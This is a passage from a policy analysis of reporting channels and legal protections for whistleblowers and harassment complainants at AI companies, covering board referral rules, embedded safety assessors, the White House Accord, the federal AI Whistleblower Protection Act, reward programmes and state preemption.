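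Complaints about executives need a stricter rule, called mandatory referral. The policy would list the posts it covers. Anyone who received a complaint about someone in one of those posts would have to send it to a named independent director within a day, without first investigating it or judging whether it was serious enough. Mandatory referral would have helped at Clinc, where the chief executive's wife was the chief operating officer.

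If complaints about executives must go to an independent director, an ambitious rival could use the rule to harass an executive with baseless complaints. The director could ask an outside lawyer to check each one, and a quick written finding would protect an innocent executive better than leaving a rumour that HR had buried the complaint. The rule also works only if the company has an independent director. At Foundation, the chief executive was the only director, so mandatory referral would have sent the complaint about his loan to him. Investors could insist on an independent board seat before investing.

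### Publishing more and buying less silence

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign asks companies to publish their reporting policies and evidence that those policies work. Publication lets staff compare what a company promised with what it did, and lets applicants compare employers. California could quite easily require companies to publish this information, because SB 53 already makes large developers publish their safety frameworks.

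Outcomes are harder to publish, because managers may distort the number of reports once investors watch it. Companies could start with figures that are harder to misuse, such as the median time to a first answer, the share of serious reports that reached a director, and the share of staff in an outside survey who knew where to report misconduct. None of these would identify a complainant, even at a small company.

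Ending non-disparagement terms would be even simpler. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 letter, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing OpenAI's terms. An employee with less money or more debt might have accepted them.

A total ban on confidentiality agreements would create a problem in harassment cases, because some complainants want privacy and companies may pay more for it. California's rule for filed claims is a reasonable compromise. It lets a settlement hide the amount but not the facts, and lets a complainant ask to keep her identity secret. A similar rule for safety concerns would let a departing researcher agree not to insult her former managers while leaving her free to criticise how they tested a model.

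### Talking to embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with some access to its staff and systems. Their job is to check models, but they may also be the first independent expert a worried employee meets, so it matters how freely employees can talk to them.

Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) dates Altman's promise to September 12. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access", including model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible.

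The terms for talking to staff are narrower. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

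Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluator METR has the opposite default, so staff may share anything outside the listed categories. It is unclear whether METR may publish what Anthropic's staff say, or how the company would treat someone who misread the list, so the comparison covers only who may speak.

Suppose the researcher who found that a biological-weapons test was missing is not on OpenAI's approved list. If she asks to talk to Apollo, OpenAI will find out before Apollo hears her concern. She would be safer using the anonymous hotline. Her concern might also fall outside the assessment. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey that included internal incidents, but its first project covers one large training run.

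OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. OpenAI has some reason for caution, because an informal remark may be wrong. But Apollo's agreement already limits what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The limits would continue to protect OpenAI from errors if any employee could speak to Apollo in private.

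Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". He is in a dispute with the company, but the terms clearly differ from the promise, whatever his view. The assessments are also short. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. The assessments are a weak substitute for a reporting channel, though they are a worthwhile start on checking models.

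A legislature could better protect staff by adding outside evaluators to the list of people to whom they can safely report. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections alongside "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. A safe harbor shields the evaluator from legal threats, but an employee who talks to the evaluator needs separate protection.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI says its assessor programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. One of the Accord's four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The commitments are voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding".

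The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include a reporting channel and a rule for sending safety concerns to directors, but none of the announced deadlines is specifically about whistleblowers.

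Koch and his co-authors object that a company under a voluntary regime can share what it likes and hide the rest. They campaign for whistleblowers, and one of them used to work at an AI laboratory. The Accord has no obvious penalty for a company that chooses a friendly auditor or gives a good one too little access. However, OpenAI had signed its four assessors within seven weeks of the Accord, while Congress has spent more than 18 months on a short whistleblower bill.

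### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

That bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would create the first federal protection written for people who report dangers from AI and fill two of the largest gaps in state law.

First, it covers independent contractors and former staff as well as employees. A self-employed biologist who reported that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses would have a federal claim if the company ended her contract for it. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the original text already includes them.

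Second, the bill does not require anyone to have broken a law. It protects reports of these problems:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

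A reasonable belief is enough for a person to report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else at the employer who she reasonably believes can investigate. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's weak security would fit the last category of problem well. The researcher with two days of testing would still have to show that the danger was specific, but she would not need to predict 50 casualties.

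A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would include her old job, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers her legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

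The bill borrows its procedure and burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The burden of proof is nearly the same as under California's section 1102.6, which favours employees. But the procedure seems to give an employee only 90 days to complain to the department. The bill separately allows her years to sue, but only if she has first filed that complaint. Congress should state the deadline for the complaint in the bill itself, because a dismissed employee may spend three months looking for a lawyer.

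The bill would not provide rewards, require companies to set up a reporting channel, or protect disclosures to journalists. An embedded assessor might count as someone "working for the employer" who can investigate, but employees should not have to rely on that argument.

Employers may fear that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would turn every technical disagreement into a lawsuit. The bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" offers some reassurance, since federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* compares the bill to many earlier laws for particular industries, including a 1978 law for nuclear energy. The bill looks ordinary beside those laws, though courts may find it harder to judge the danger of an unreleased model than that of a physical defect such as a cracked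 pipe.

The bill has not passed. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered an amendment to add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley also tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5.

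The defence bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and it is unclear whether the amendment will survive. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has supporters in both parties, so it could still pass after the change, but someone would have to reintroduce it.

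States could act sooner. A Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue and required safety plans and incident reports. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House told the state's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and that the bill died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, said in December that he would bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

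### A public office that pays for tips

At best, protection compensates an employee for what she has lost. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a version of the SEC's whistleblower programme for AI regulation, with an office that would receive and investigate tips, protect the people who send them and pay for the useful ones.

To learn what motivates whistleblowers, they drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri spent about 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields on the person, the wrongdoing and what happened next. Results are given as ranges where evidence was missing. Retaliation, for example, is put at 57%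 to 67%, because 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered it and three more may have.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also bore a grudge. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. At least four in ten had feared retaliation, and a similar share had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them.

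Their ten recommendations are:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban before anyone has to sue.
4. Offer witness protection when there are threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Secure the office's computers so that nobody can steal the names.
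7. Give the office enough staff and money to read the tips properly.
8. Publicise it through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust, for instance with endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Add an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Beri and Baker's sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show what separates them from colleagues who stayed silent or were ignored. Famous whistleblowers are also less likely to be anonymous, which probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity, while more than half of reports to company hotlines are anonymous. With only 30 cases, even a representative sample that found 57% would be compatible with a true figure of about 39% to 73%. Beri and Baker acknowledge all three problems. The case for rewards rests more on experiments and the SEC's record than on their sample.

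Rewards also depend on fines. At the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would mean a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI, but larger fines would matter more. A researcher who reports a danger that doesn't violate any law would get no reward, because there is no fine to share.

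Beri and Baker argue that false tips, a worry for critics of rewards, do little harm unless the office receiving them acts on them. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people, so a programme can reject almost every tip. But Beri and Baker warn that this requires enough staff, and the SEC's office has had only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips.

Rewards might also tempt employees to skip internal channels, but the SEC's figures on its award winners suggest this risk is exaggerated. An AI office could reduce it further by paying larger rewards to people who first gave the company a fair chance to respond.

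### Could a federal law remove state protections?

A weak federal law could leave staff worse off if it replaced stronger state laws. That worry grew in the autumn of 2026, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI risk, concluded that it would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York, though his main criticism was about who could halt a dangerous model.

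Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft also appears to leave state whistleblower laws alone. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft lets states keep making such laws and added that Anthropic would revise the language on state powers.

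A federal law could still weaken state whistleblower protections indirectly. If it cancelled California's rules on safety frameworks and incidents, an employee covered by SB 53 would have fewer violations to report, even though the clause protecting her remained in force. California's general whistleblower law would fill part of the gap, because it also covers breaches of federal law, but it is weaker where trade secrets are involved. Congress could avoid the problem by specifying that state protections also apply to reports about the new federal duties.

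One competitor to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would stop states from adding duties in much the same three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would keep state laws that apply to everyone. General whistleblower and harassment law should therefore survive, but SB 53's reporting channel is less certain to, because it applies only to AI developers. On November 19, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would keep state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text.

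In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The draft's effect on whistleblower rules is unclear. A single national law appeals to companies because they would not have to follow 50 different ones. That is a fair argument about incident forms and audit standards, but a weaker one about bans on retaliation, since a company can obey every state's version by not punishing people who report.

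### Secrets, mistakes, small firms and busy boards

Companies raise the same few objections to almost all these reforms, but the objections are much stronger against some than others.

Protecting trade secrets is a serious reason to resist the fourth "Right to Warn" principle, because nobody can take back a published secret. It is a weaker reason to resist reports to an independent director, a regulator or an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

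Some reports will be mistaken, and how much harm they do depends on how the company responds. Automatically halting a release for every safety concern would give each employee a veto, and the rule would soon lose support. The company can instead require a qualified person to answer each concern within two days, before the release if possible, which takes a few hours when the concern is mistaken. Directors can reserve delays for concerns that nobody has managed to answer.

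Small companies cannot afford a compliance department or an ombudsperson. SB 53 deals with this by requiring an internal reporting channel only at large developers. The federal bill covers employers of any size but does not require them to set up a new office, so they would face costs mainly if accused of retaliation. Several start-ups could share one outside intake service, and their investors could pay for it.

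A direct reporting line need not overload a board. At NAVEX's median rate, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would make about 87 reports a year. If one in 20 concerned a senior executive or a grave danger, directors would receive four or five, which is manageable. They would be overloaded if the line also brought them every dispute about pay or product design, so an outside reader should sort the reports first, using categories the directors have approved.

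### Who would benefit

Most of the recent proposals are for people who report dangers from AI. Someone who reports harassment would gain more from changes inside the company.

| Reform | Harassment complainants | Safety whistleblowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside intake or ombudsperson | Yes, especially if HR works for the accused | Yes, if it can find a technical expert quickly |
| Line to independent directors | Yes, when the accused is senior | Yes |
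| Line to Anthropic's Trust | Rarely | Yes, if the board ignored a warning |
| Mandatory referral of complaints about executives | Yes, more than any other reform | Only if an executive is accused |
| Published policies and outcomes | Yes, if the figures include harassment | Yes |
| End to non-disparagement terms | Yes, though the law already helps | Yes |
| Free contact with assessors | No | Yes |
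| White House Accord | Nothing announced so far | Perhaps, through audits and controls |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Doubtful | Yes, including contractors |
| Public office with rewards | No | Only if someone broke a law and paid a large fine |

The federal bill's entry is doubtful because the bill loosely covers any violation of federal law "committed during" the development of AI. Read literally, that phrase could include sexual harassment of an engineer while she was building a model. But a court might well decide that Congress meant something narrower, and she already has a claim under harassment law.

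An employee at a 40-person start-up may still have difficulty finding someone safe to tell about misconduct. An outside intake service and one independent director would solve much of this problem, and neither requires new legislation. Founders may see no reason to add them before something goes wrong, but investors could make both a condition of the next funding round, when founders have the most reason to agree.
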